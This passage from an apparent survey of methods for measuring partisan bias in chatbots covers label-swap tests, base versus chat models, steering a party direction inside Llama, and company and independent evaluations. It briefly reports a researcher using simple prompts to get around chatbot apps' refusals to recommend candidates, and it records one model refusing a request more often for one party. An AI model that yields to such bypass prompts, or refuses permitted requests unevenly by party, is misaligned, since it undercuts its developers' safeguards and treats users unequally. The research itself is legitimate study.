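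A researcher can avoid these problems by putting the facts in the prompt. The prompt might give an invented record, in which a party introduced 12 health bills, blocked 5 and missed 3 votes, and ask the model to describe the party's year. The researcher then swaps the party label and leaves the record unchanged. Equal treatment and accuracy both require the same wording for the two parties, so a consistent gap fails both standards. This test can't show whether the model describes the real parties accurately, because the prompt supplies the facts.

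## Comparing base models with chatbots

A gap in how a chatbot describes the two parties could come from its base model or from the chat training that followed. Researchers can investigate this by running the same label swap on the base model and on the chat model made from it. The comparison needs care because chat training changes how a model answers almost any question, and researchers could mistake that change in style for a change in what the model associates with each party.

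### Making the comparison fair

A chatbot should be compared with the base model it was trained from, because base models from different companies already differ in their vocabulary. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave two small base models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the possible answers by probability. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher than Google's Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communal words higher. Comparing a Gemma base model with a Llama chatbot would mix this difference with the effect of chat training.

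The prompts also have to work for both versions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave several models a political questionnaire, and the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" all 1,222 times, which is no evidence of its politics. The problem was less obvious with the base version of Llama 70B. Its probability of answering "yes" averaged 55% and varied by only about 9 points between questions, compared with 41 points for the chat version, so the content of the questions seems to have had little effect on the base model's answers. Sentence openings suit base models much better. A few pairs of opposite statements will show whether a model agrees with everything.

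A base model receives bare text, while a chat model normally receives the same text between markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Running the chat model both with and without those markers shows how much of the difference between the two models comes from the format.

The last requirement is to count refusals, balanced boilerplate and actual descriptions separately. Boilerplate means sentences like "This is a complex and sensitive topic", which would fit almost any political question. It's best to sort sentences rather than whole answers, because many answers open with boilerplate and then describe the party.

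Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) show in *Whose Side Are You On?* how much this sorting can matter. They showed models politicians' social media posts and asked about each post in five ways, with "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "not sure" as the possible answers. They then measured how well a model's five answers agreed.

| Model | Version | Neutral answers | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, without neutral or unsure answers |
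|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| | Chat | 11.4% | 61.7% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 3.1% | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| | Chat | 22.1% | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Base | 5.1% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| | Chat | 16.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% |

Gemma's measured consistency drops sharply after chat training because the chatbot answers "neutral" to some phrasings of a question and not to others. The drop disappears when neutral and unsure answers are excluded, so the chatbot isn't switching sides more often than the base model.

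### How hedging can hide a gap

Suppose a base model uses an agency word in 30% of its answers about Republicans and 20% of its answers about Democrats. After chat training, 60% of the answers about each party are boilerplate with no agency words, and the other 40% describe the party and use agency words at the old rates. The gap is still 10 points among the answers that describe a party, but across all answers the rates are now 12% and 8%, a gap of 4 points. With 200 independent answers per party, z falls from about 2.3 to 1.3, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

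Boilerplate can also dilute a description without replacing it. Suppose a model describes each party in 20 words, using two agency words for one party and one for the other. The rates are 10 and 5 per 100 words. Adding 80 words to each description about the diversity of opinion within the party reduces the rates to 2 and 1. The difference falls from 5 to 1 but the ratio is still 2 to 1, which is a good reason to report ratios as well as differences.

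A study should therefore report the gap across all answers, which is what users see, and the gap among actual descriptions. The second gap can mislead because chat training may replace the most partisan answers with boilerplate first, and may do so more often for one party. Reporting the share of boilerplate for each party, as with refusals, lets readers see any such difference.

With an open model, a researcher can avoid most of the boilerplate by writing the start of the answer, such as "Republicans in Congress are known for", and comparing the next word's probabilities with those after "Democrats in Congress are known for".

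### A party direction inside a chat model

Researchers can also study how a model's internal numbers represent the parties. *The Amplifying Mirror*, by the political scientist Wendy Tam, did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of a small open model from Meta. The model processes each token of a text through 32 layers of calculation. After each layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state, represents the token and information from the words before it.

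A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a text from its hidden state. Tam trained one for each layer on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, posted between 2016 and 2023, to predict the author's party:

party score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The h values are the hidden state, and the w values are weights chosen so that Republican tweets score high and Democratic tweets score low. The weights define a direction. Moving a hidden state along it raises the probe's score, and moving it the opposite way lowers it.

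The probes did little better than guessing in the first few layers. They improved quickly up to layer 14 and only slightly after that. Tam focused on layer 18, where the signal was stable and later layers could still respond to a change.

At that layer, the AUC was 0.945. On tweets held back from training, which are a fairer test, it was 0.935. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

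The parties' average scores differed by 1.94 standard deviations (Cohen's d). *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up study, reports averages of 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones, a gap of 0.166. The standard deviation within a party is about 0.086, so d is a little over 1.9. That is a large difference, though the two groups' scores still overlap.

When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly only 64.4% of the time. The hidden states apparently contain more information about party than its answers do. However, the probe was trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, and a probe can find information that the model never uses when it writes.

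The steering test checks whether the model does use it. While the model is generating text, a program changes the hidden state at layer 18:

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

A positive strength pushes the model toward the Republican side and a negative one toward the Democratic. Tam also tried removing the party component. The test used 150 prompts and pushes equal to 15–30% of the hidden state's size. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a sentence about fairer and more effective health care. When pushed right, it completed the same prompt with "a nightmare for taxpayers". Completions described Bernie Sanders as either "a champion of the working class" or "the radical left". Some included invented quotations from real politicians on the matching side.

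The direction can affect which words the model chooses, but *The Neutral Mask* reports that steering sometimes had the opposite effect to the one intended. On repealing Obamacare, for example, steering the model either way produced text against repeal. Removing the party component didn't reliably produce neutral text either. Without it, the model produced text calling Medicare for All "a step back for patient care".

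### Party, topic or format?

Members of Congress choose what to tweet about, so if Democrats write more about voting rights and Republicans more about the border, a probe can predict party from the subject alone. The study reports no test that controls for topic.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into features and see what the direction consists of. One strongly Republican feature activated on attacks on the government over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and a strongly Democratic one activated on tweets about voting rights and democracy. For each feature, the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from one party. But both features combine a subject with an attitude toward it, and the Republican one may partly reflect the party being in opposition.

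Two of Tam's checks bear on whether the direction is independent of topic, but neither settles it. In the first, a simpler direction, drawn from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican tweet, had an AUC of only 0.715. The party signal therefore involves more than a single difference in averages, but some of the extra information could still be about topic. In the second, Tam steered the model on five prompts with no explicit political content. The answers changed for the American Dream, places to live and the problems of young people, but not for cars or home energy. The direction therefore affects some answers to questions that aren't obviously political, but it could still depend on topic.

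The steering results are the best evidence against a pure topic effect, because the prompt "Medicare for All would" fixes the subject and the model still reversed its position. The direction probably contains both topic and attitude, in unknown proportions. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that measuring politics along a single axis can confuse separate concepts in this way, and use several dimensions instead.

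A better test would train the probe on tweets about some topics and test it on tweets about others, with equal numbers from each party on every topic. It should also keep all of a member's tweets in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising individual writers. The most useful addition for us would be sentences that are identical except for the party label, because they would test how a model writes about party members, whereas Tam's tweets show how the members themselves write.

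Format also affects the party score, so a chatbot can score as slightly Republican because it answers with a numbered list. *The Neutral Mask* found that one feature with a slight Republican lean responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal language, whatever the subject. This feature contributed more than any other to the chat model's party score on 83 of 84 prompts, apparently because chat models often write that way.

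### What chat training changed

For the follow-up, Tam gave 84 sentence openings to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the party score at layer 18. Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the chat model, a range less than a quarter as wide.

The text changed in a similar way. The base model continued "The ACLU fights for" in the organisation's own voice, using "we", and did the same for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The chat model described each organisation from outside and listed its positions. On abortion, the base model wrote that access should be "a right, not a privilege", while the chat model called the issue "a complex and sensitive topic". The base model's text didn't consistently favour one side, since it also wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people".

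The fourfold compression is hard to interpret. Tam trained the probe only on the chat model and warns that a base model's score doesn't necessarily reflect party. The prompt format may also be partly responsible. The chat model often restarted the sentence instead of continuing it, which suggests that its prompts included the usual chat markers. If Tam took its hidden state at the last marker, every prompt ended in the same token, and that alone could make the scores more alike. The choice of token can matter. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found that political differences inside the same chat model were about half as large when they averaged over a prompt's tokens instead of using only the last.

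The steering results are more informative. Tam steered both versions along five individual features, two political and three stylistic, using 12 prompts. The base model called diversity programmes "a moral imperative" when steered toward progressive advocacy and "a joke" when steered toward anti-Biden rhetoric. The chat model gave a balanced description both times. Tam had found these features in the chat model, but they also steer the base model in the expected direction, which suggests that the structure existed before chat training.

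Tam concludes that chat training cut the link between this structure and the text, but "weakened" would be safer, because in the first study a push along the whole party direction did change what the chat model wrote. Pushes along the two political features moved the party score only about an eighth as far as an equally strong push along the whole direction, which may partly explain why they had so little effect on the chat model's text. Both models' party scores moved equally, but that isn't evidence that the models work alike, because adding the same numbers to any hidden state changes the score by the same amount.

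The two studies show that the chat model still distinguishes the parties very well internally while writing mostly balanced text. Nobody trained a probe on the base model, so the studies can't show whether the party signal became stronger or weaker.

### Associations with "good" and "strong"

Neither of Tam's studies measured moral or agency vocabulary. Kozlowski and colleagues came closer, using the same chat model. They took ten pairs of opposite words, calculated the difference between the hidden states in each pair, and averaged these differences to get a "good–bad" axis. They built 32 other axes the same way, including "strong–weak" and "liberal–conservative". If the liberal end of one axis points the same way as the good end of another, the cosine between the two axes is positive.

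With no instructions, the liberal–conservative axis was almost unrelated to "good–bad" or "strong–weak". When the researchers told the model to respond "as an American liberal Democrat", the cosines rose to 0.39 for "good" and 0.37 for "strong". For a conservative Republican they were −0.47 and −0.46, so conservatism now aligned with goodness and strength. Seven other chat models with up to 70 billion parameters changed similarly when given the two roles.

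Claims of "hidden bias" need caution, because a model can contain both parties' associations and favour neither until something in the prompt calls up one side. The earlier paper *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) also found directions inside models for liberal and conservative perspectives. Finding such a direction shows that a model can tell the sides apart, but not that it prefers one.

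"Good" is broader than "moral", though, and "strong" is only part of agency. The axes also concern ideologies, so the result could differ for the words "Democrats" and "Republicans".

### Why another study found a liberal lean

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, tested the same pair, Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, and seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They gave both versions 12 questionnaires on political attitudes. On average, the chat version's answers were more liberal by 11% of the scale.

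That average depends heavily on one questionnaire. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on a sexism scale, such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", and the chat model disagreed with all of them. This produced a shift of 95%. Without that scale, the average shift is about 3%. The base model may have been agreeing automatically, much as OLMo said "no".

The other results were mixed. Seven of the 12 scales moved in a liberal direction, four in a conservative one, and one stayed the same. The only scale about the parties themselves, party identification, moved from slightly Democratic to the exact midpoint.

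Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much fine-tuning had affected their politics. The estimates averaged about 11% as well, but the agreement is weak evidence because, as the researchers point out, the models have no record of how each stage of training changed them.

Other evidence also suggests that chat training moves stated opinions to the left. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work in which base models were often fairly neutral, while chat models leaned left on both economic and cultural questions. Rozado's finding of a milder skew in base models fits this pattern.

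Tam's explanation is that questionnaires remove the option of a balanced answer. An invented example shows how this could work:

| Model | Balanced answer | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning when it has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chat | 94% | 4% | 2% | 67% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that a forced choice keeps the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning answers found in open text. The chat model looks far more neutral than the base model in open text, where 94% of its answers take no side, but it looks clearly left-leaning on a questionnaire that forces a choice. At a temperature of 0, it would pick the left-leaning answer every time.

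So the chat model could represent both parties in detail internally, write balanced text when it can answer freely, and still lean left when it has to choose from fixed answers. The internal tests, the open answers and the questionnaires would each have measured a real property of the model. This account is plausible but untested, because no study has yet made all three measurements with the same prompts.

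Tam may also be too generous to the open answers, judging them neutral mainly because they presented several perspectives. The rerun of the Washington Post test showed that answers can present both sides and still favour one. Counting the moral and agency words in the open answers might reveal a difference that the format hides.

The review also discusses similar results for race and gender, where chat training often reduces openly biased statements but can leave indirect associations. Party labels could follow the same pattern, though the aim of chat training is different. Developers want models to reject racist statements, but with the parties they mostly want models to avoid taking sides.

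### Where the associations come from

If the party structure predates chat training, it probably comes from the base model's training text. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from each stage of three open models' training data and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

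| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning text was more common at every stage. The chat training data contained less political text, but that text was much more one-sided. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

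Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. The OLMo 3 base model's positions had a correlation of 0.91–0.92 with its pretraining data, and this rose to 0.96 after training on example conversations. The researchers take this as a sign that the match between data and opinions forms mostly during pretraining.

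That is reasonable, but the correlations can't show which text was responsible. Each rests on only eight issues. Positions in the four pretraining collections also correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. A correlation ignores the strength of the positions, so chat training could make every opinion more extreme without changing the correlation much. In most cases, the chat models did express the same positions more strongly.

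The study measured support for policies, not descriptions of parties. Left-leaning and right-leaning writers may well describe the opposing party more harshly, but nobody appears to have counted the moral and agency words around the party names in this data. Because OLMo's training data and intermediate versions are public, a researcher could make that count at each stage and compare it with what the model writes.

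Chat training can also add preferences through the reward models that score a chatbot's answers. In 2024, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* found a left-leaning bias in reward models, even ones trained only to prefer true statements. The paper didn't establish where the bias came from.

Christian and colleagues later found evidence that some of a reward model's preferences come from its base model. Among the ten reward models they tested, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to agency words like "freedom", while those built on Gemma did so for communal words like "love". They then trained new reward models from both families on the same human preferences. The difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. In most of their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons between answers to largely remove it, and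 some reward models trained on over 630,000 still showed a clear difference.

This shows that a preference for agency vocabulary can persist from pretraining into the tools that shape a chatbot. It doesn't explain the political bias found in 2024, because the prompts didn't mention parties. The preference might raise the number of agency words equally for both parties, so a comparison of base and chat models should measure the gap between the parties as well as the totals.

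### Small open models and the leading chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Both of Tam's studies and the base–chat test by Neuman and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The models in Osman and colleagues' matched pairs had at most 14 billion parameters, and those in the training-data study had 7 to 12 billion. Kozlowski and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only chat models. Larger models may organise political information differently, and newer training methods may affect it differently.

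No published study appears to have run a comparable test on the leading commercial models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't train probes on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies don't release the models' internal numbers, and they usually can't query the base versions either. Osman and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but could only examine its answers. In their US results, most models favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans. Those posts differed in content as well as party, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the party label.

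The companies have both the base and chatbot versions of their models and could compare them. Without that comparison, an outside researcher can measure how a leading chatbot describes the two parties, but can't tell whether chat training created the gap between the descriptions, reduced it or hid it behind boilerplate.

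## Checking keyword results against readers and model behaviour

A gap in agency words can be statistically significant and still make no difference to readers. If a chatbot uses "push" slightly more often when describing one party across hundreds of answers, a program will detect the pattern, but a person who reads three of those answers probably won't.

Matched vocabulary can also hide a lean. In this invented pair, which would work equally well with the parties reversed, the moral and agency words are the same:

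- Democrats in Congress fight for fair taxes, and most economists expect their plan to work.
- Republicans in Congress fight for fair taxes, and most economists expect their plan to fail.

These sentences get the same keyword count, although almost any reader would see a difference between them. Researchers can check for both problems by showing the model's answers to people and by testing its behaviour in ways that don't depend on its vocabulary.

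### What 180,126 human ratings show

In a study published in 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They showed Americans the anonymised answers side by side and asked them to judge the answers' political slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* lists 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, or 18 each.

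Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were close to neutral on average. xAI's models had the second-largest perceived slant, although the company advertises unbiased output. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

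Democrats mostly agreed, so Republican suspicion of technology companies can't explain the whole result. But these models are now old, and the questions were about policies, not about what the parties are like.

The ratings also provide little information about the effect of individual words. In one answer, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", and people rated the answer as left-leaning. "Fairness" is moral vocabulary, so it might have contributed to that rating. But the answer also took a side and left out victims' families and deterrence, and a single rating of the whole text can't separate these possible causes.

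The same problem affects the study's most useful practical finding. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers contained more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex", and people found them less slanted. But the instruction also changed the arguments. A Google model, for example, gave strong points for and against the death penalty. Adding "complex" to a one-sided answer might therefore not make it seem any less slanted.

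The large number of judgments does not show whether the word "fairness" makes an answer sound left-wing. The judgments covered 720 combinations of model and topic (24 models × 30 topics), and more raters would only give a more precise estimate of how people see those answers. To isolate the word's effect, a researcher needs many answers that differ in that word and little else.

Such answers are easy to create by editing. One group of readers could see "Republicans push for lower taxes" and another "Republicans believe in lower taxes", and both groups would rate how principled and how forceful the party sounds. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, then 400 readers per version give a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points on the difference. That is precise enough to detect an effect of half a point but not one of a twentieth of a point. The test should include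 readers from both parties and many sentences, each tested with both parties' names.

Readers' ratings of unedited answers can still validate a keyword score as a whole. If the prompts with the biggest keyword gaps between the parties are also the ones where readers see the biggest differences, the score is tracking something readers notice, even if particular words aren't the cause.

### OpenAI's five axes

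Surveys on this scale are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so companies mostly use a model as the grader. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer on five axes:

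| Axis | What the grader penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

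Asymmetric coverage is the grader's closest measure of a gap between party descriptions, but the grader checks for it only within a single answer. If a model described Democrats by their values in one chat and Republicans by their tactics in another, both answers might pass.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The scale is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score 0. It measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so a model that sometimes favoured each party could get the same score as one that always favoured Democrats. However, OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

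OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer score. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on health, hallucinations and alignment, but none of these includes a test of political bias.

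### Anthropic's paired prompts

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) is closer to a label swap because it scores answers in pairs. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, written from opposing political perspectives, that request the same kind of help, such as an essay, a story or a joke. One published example is about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness, which means giving both requests similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also graded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

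The latest Claude scores are higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website whose work needs some caution, found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the 99%, so comparing it with the 2025 scores is unsafe.

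The site also ran 36 pairs of its own. Two judges from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the margins of error extend as low as 82%, so the true rate could be 99% or much lower. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did worse on one repeated request for an email involving a neighbour, declining 7 times out of 10 in the Republican version and once out of 10 in the Democratic version. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 50, though the more pairs a test has, the more likely it is that at least one will show such a difference by chance.

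A model can score almost perfectly for even-handedness and still show a keyword gap. Suppose that in all 1,350 pairs, the answer for one party contains three moral words and the answer for the other contains two. A grader comparing depth and evidence would have no reason to fail any single pair, but the totals would be 4,050 moral words for one party and 2,700 for the other. Anthropic acknowledges that word choice varies even in balanced answers, and says it chose a middle course between missing subtle bias and setting a standard no model could meet. Keyword counts are better than paired grading at detecting small differences that recur, but worse at detecting a large difference in a few answers.

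### When the judge is a model

Both companies used their own models as graders, and those graders, GPT-5 thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the models being graded. A grader that has learned to treat one side's framing as neutral will pass answers with that framing, and a model trained in a similar way will tend to write such answers.

Anthropic checked for this by using other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar test. However, graders who pass most pairs will often agree by chance, and the six models' scores averaged about 90%. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. The observed 92% is 10 points above that, out of a possible 18, which is moderate agreement. Models could also agree more than people do because they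 miss the same problems.

The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade because that answer didn't do what the user had asked.

A model used as a judge can also make other models look more biased than they are. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A judge that did this would report a left-wing slant where there was none. The models also correctly identified only 19.2% of "Far Left" content and 2.0% of "Far Right" content, so anyone using them to compare the two extremes would get a distorted count.

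Researchers can test the judge for party bias with a label swap, in which they exchange the party names in each answer, change nothing else and have the judge score both versions. If it rates a description 4 out of 7 for agency with "Democrats" in it and 5 with "Republicans", the extra point comes from the judge. Some swapped texts will be false, such as one crediting Republicans with passing Obamacare, and researchers should leave these out because the judge may react to the error.

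### Slant without a change in tone

Biased judges would distort the Princeton audit of 160 ChatGPT users less than they would distort a label swap. The audit's two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, received all four answers to a question together, in random order. If a judge rated every answer half a point too Democratic, the error would cancel out when the researchers calculated the difference between ratings with ChatGPT's memory on and off. In a label swap, the party's name differs between the answers, so a judge's bias about that name remains in the result.

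The Algorithms+Elections Project found that memory moved answers slightly toward the user's party, most likely by changing what the answers emphasised. The effect was largest for questions about the news. In one case, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer without memory scored 0, and the one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democrat. This case is far from typical, because the average effect was tiny.

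The researchers found no substantial difference in tone, which is a problem for any method that relies on positive and negative words. Suppose someone asks where a senator stands on drug prices. One answer mentions a vote to let Medicare negotiate prices, and another mentions donations from drug companies. Neither contains praise or an insult, and both may be true, but they leave very different impressions. A list of moral words would match nothing in either answer. A list of agency words might match the description of the vote, but it couldn't show that the same answer left out the donations.

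A keyword study should therefore measure emphasis as well. The Princeton researchers recorded answer length, the sources cited and which candidate ChatGPT named first, none of which requires a judge. A study of the parties could also count the arguments for each side and record the subjects each description covers.

The audit's findings are preliminary, though, and a rough measure of tone could miss a shift this small. The audit also compared memory settings, so its tone result doesn't rule out a difference between answers about Democrats and answers about Republicans.

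### Forcing a model to vote

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested behaviour more directly. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt named the race but no candidates or parties, and it ended "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Both models could search the web. The counts below cover three runs per race and come from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that used the study's public data.

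| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The study's headline figures, 97% Democratic for GPT and 92% Republican for Grok, leave out refusals and other candidates. As shares of all answers, they fall to 75% and 66%, which are still lopsided. The local electorate mattered less than one might expect. Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), summarising TechCrunch's report on the test, says that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

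OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, because it used a developer interface (API) and a prompt that demanded a recommendation. This is largely right about ordinary users. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to answer the same question, and people seldom ask it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found requests for voting choices in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.

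However, people do sometimes want a recommendation. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, but Convovo didn't test either. Parikh also used simple prompts to bypass the apps' restrictions and get them to choose, and their choices mostly matched the API's. The demand for a choice also doesn't explain why two models given the same prompt chose opposite parties.

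The topics the models searched for may be part of the explanation. GPT was more likely to search for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also sometimes looked up only the Democrat. When Parikh turned search off and supplied the candidates' names in 30 races, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in the model itself and that Grok's comes from its searches.

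The conclusion about Grok is less secure. As 林 points out, both the search setting and the information in the prompt changed in the test with names. In the full version, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, which leaves little evidence of what it would choose without search. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers could neither read nor remove.

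The models' choices between the parties don't measure the vocabulary they use to describe them. A model could pick Democrats almost every time and describe both parties in similar terms, or it could call one party "principled" more often and still refuse to vote. Convovo has published the individual answers, so someone could count the moral and agency words in the reasons the models gave. If those counts favoured the same party as the choices, the evidence for a general preference would be stronger.

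### A checklist for published claims

1. Which words did the researchers count? Check whether they were praise or blame, and whether they described voters or politicians.
2. Did anything besides the party label change? Look for differences in the topic, the date, the user's memory settings and web search.
3. How many different prompts were there, and did a permutation test swap the labels prompt by prompt?
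4. Did the researchers test the keywords on new answers, or on the ones where they found them?
5. Where did the refusals and boilerplate go? Recalculate the percentage with them included.
6. Does the gap remain when both parties are described on the same subject, without a tight word limit like the one in the Washington Post test?
7. Which baseline did the researchers use: equal treatment, human writing or the parties' records?
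8. Who made the judge, and does its score change when only the party names do?
9. Did readers from both parties notice the difference? If nobody asked them, the claim is about word counts and not about what people take from the answers.
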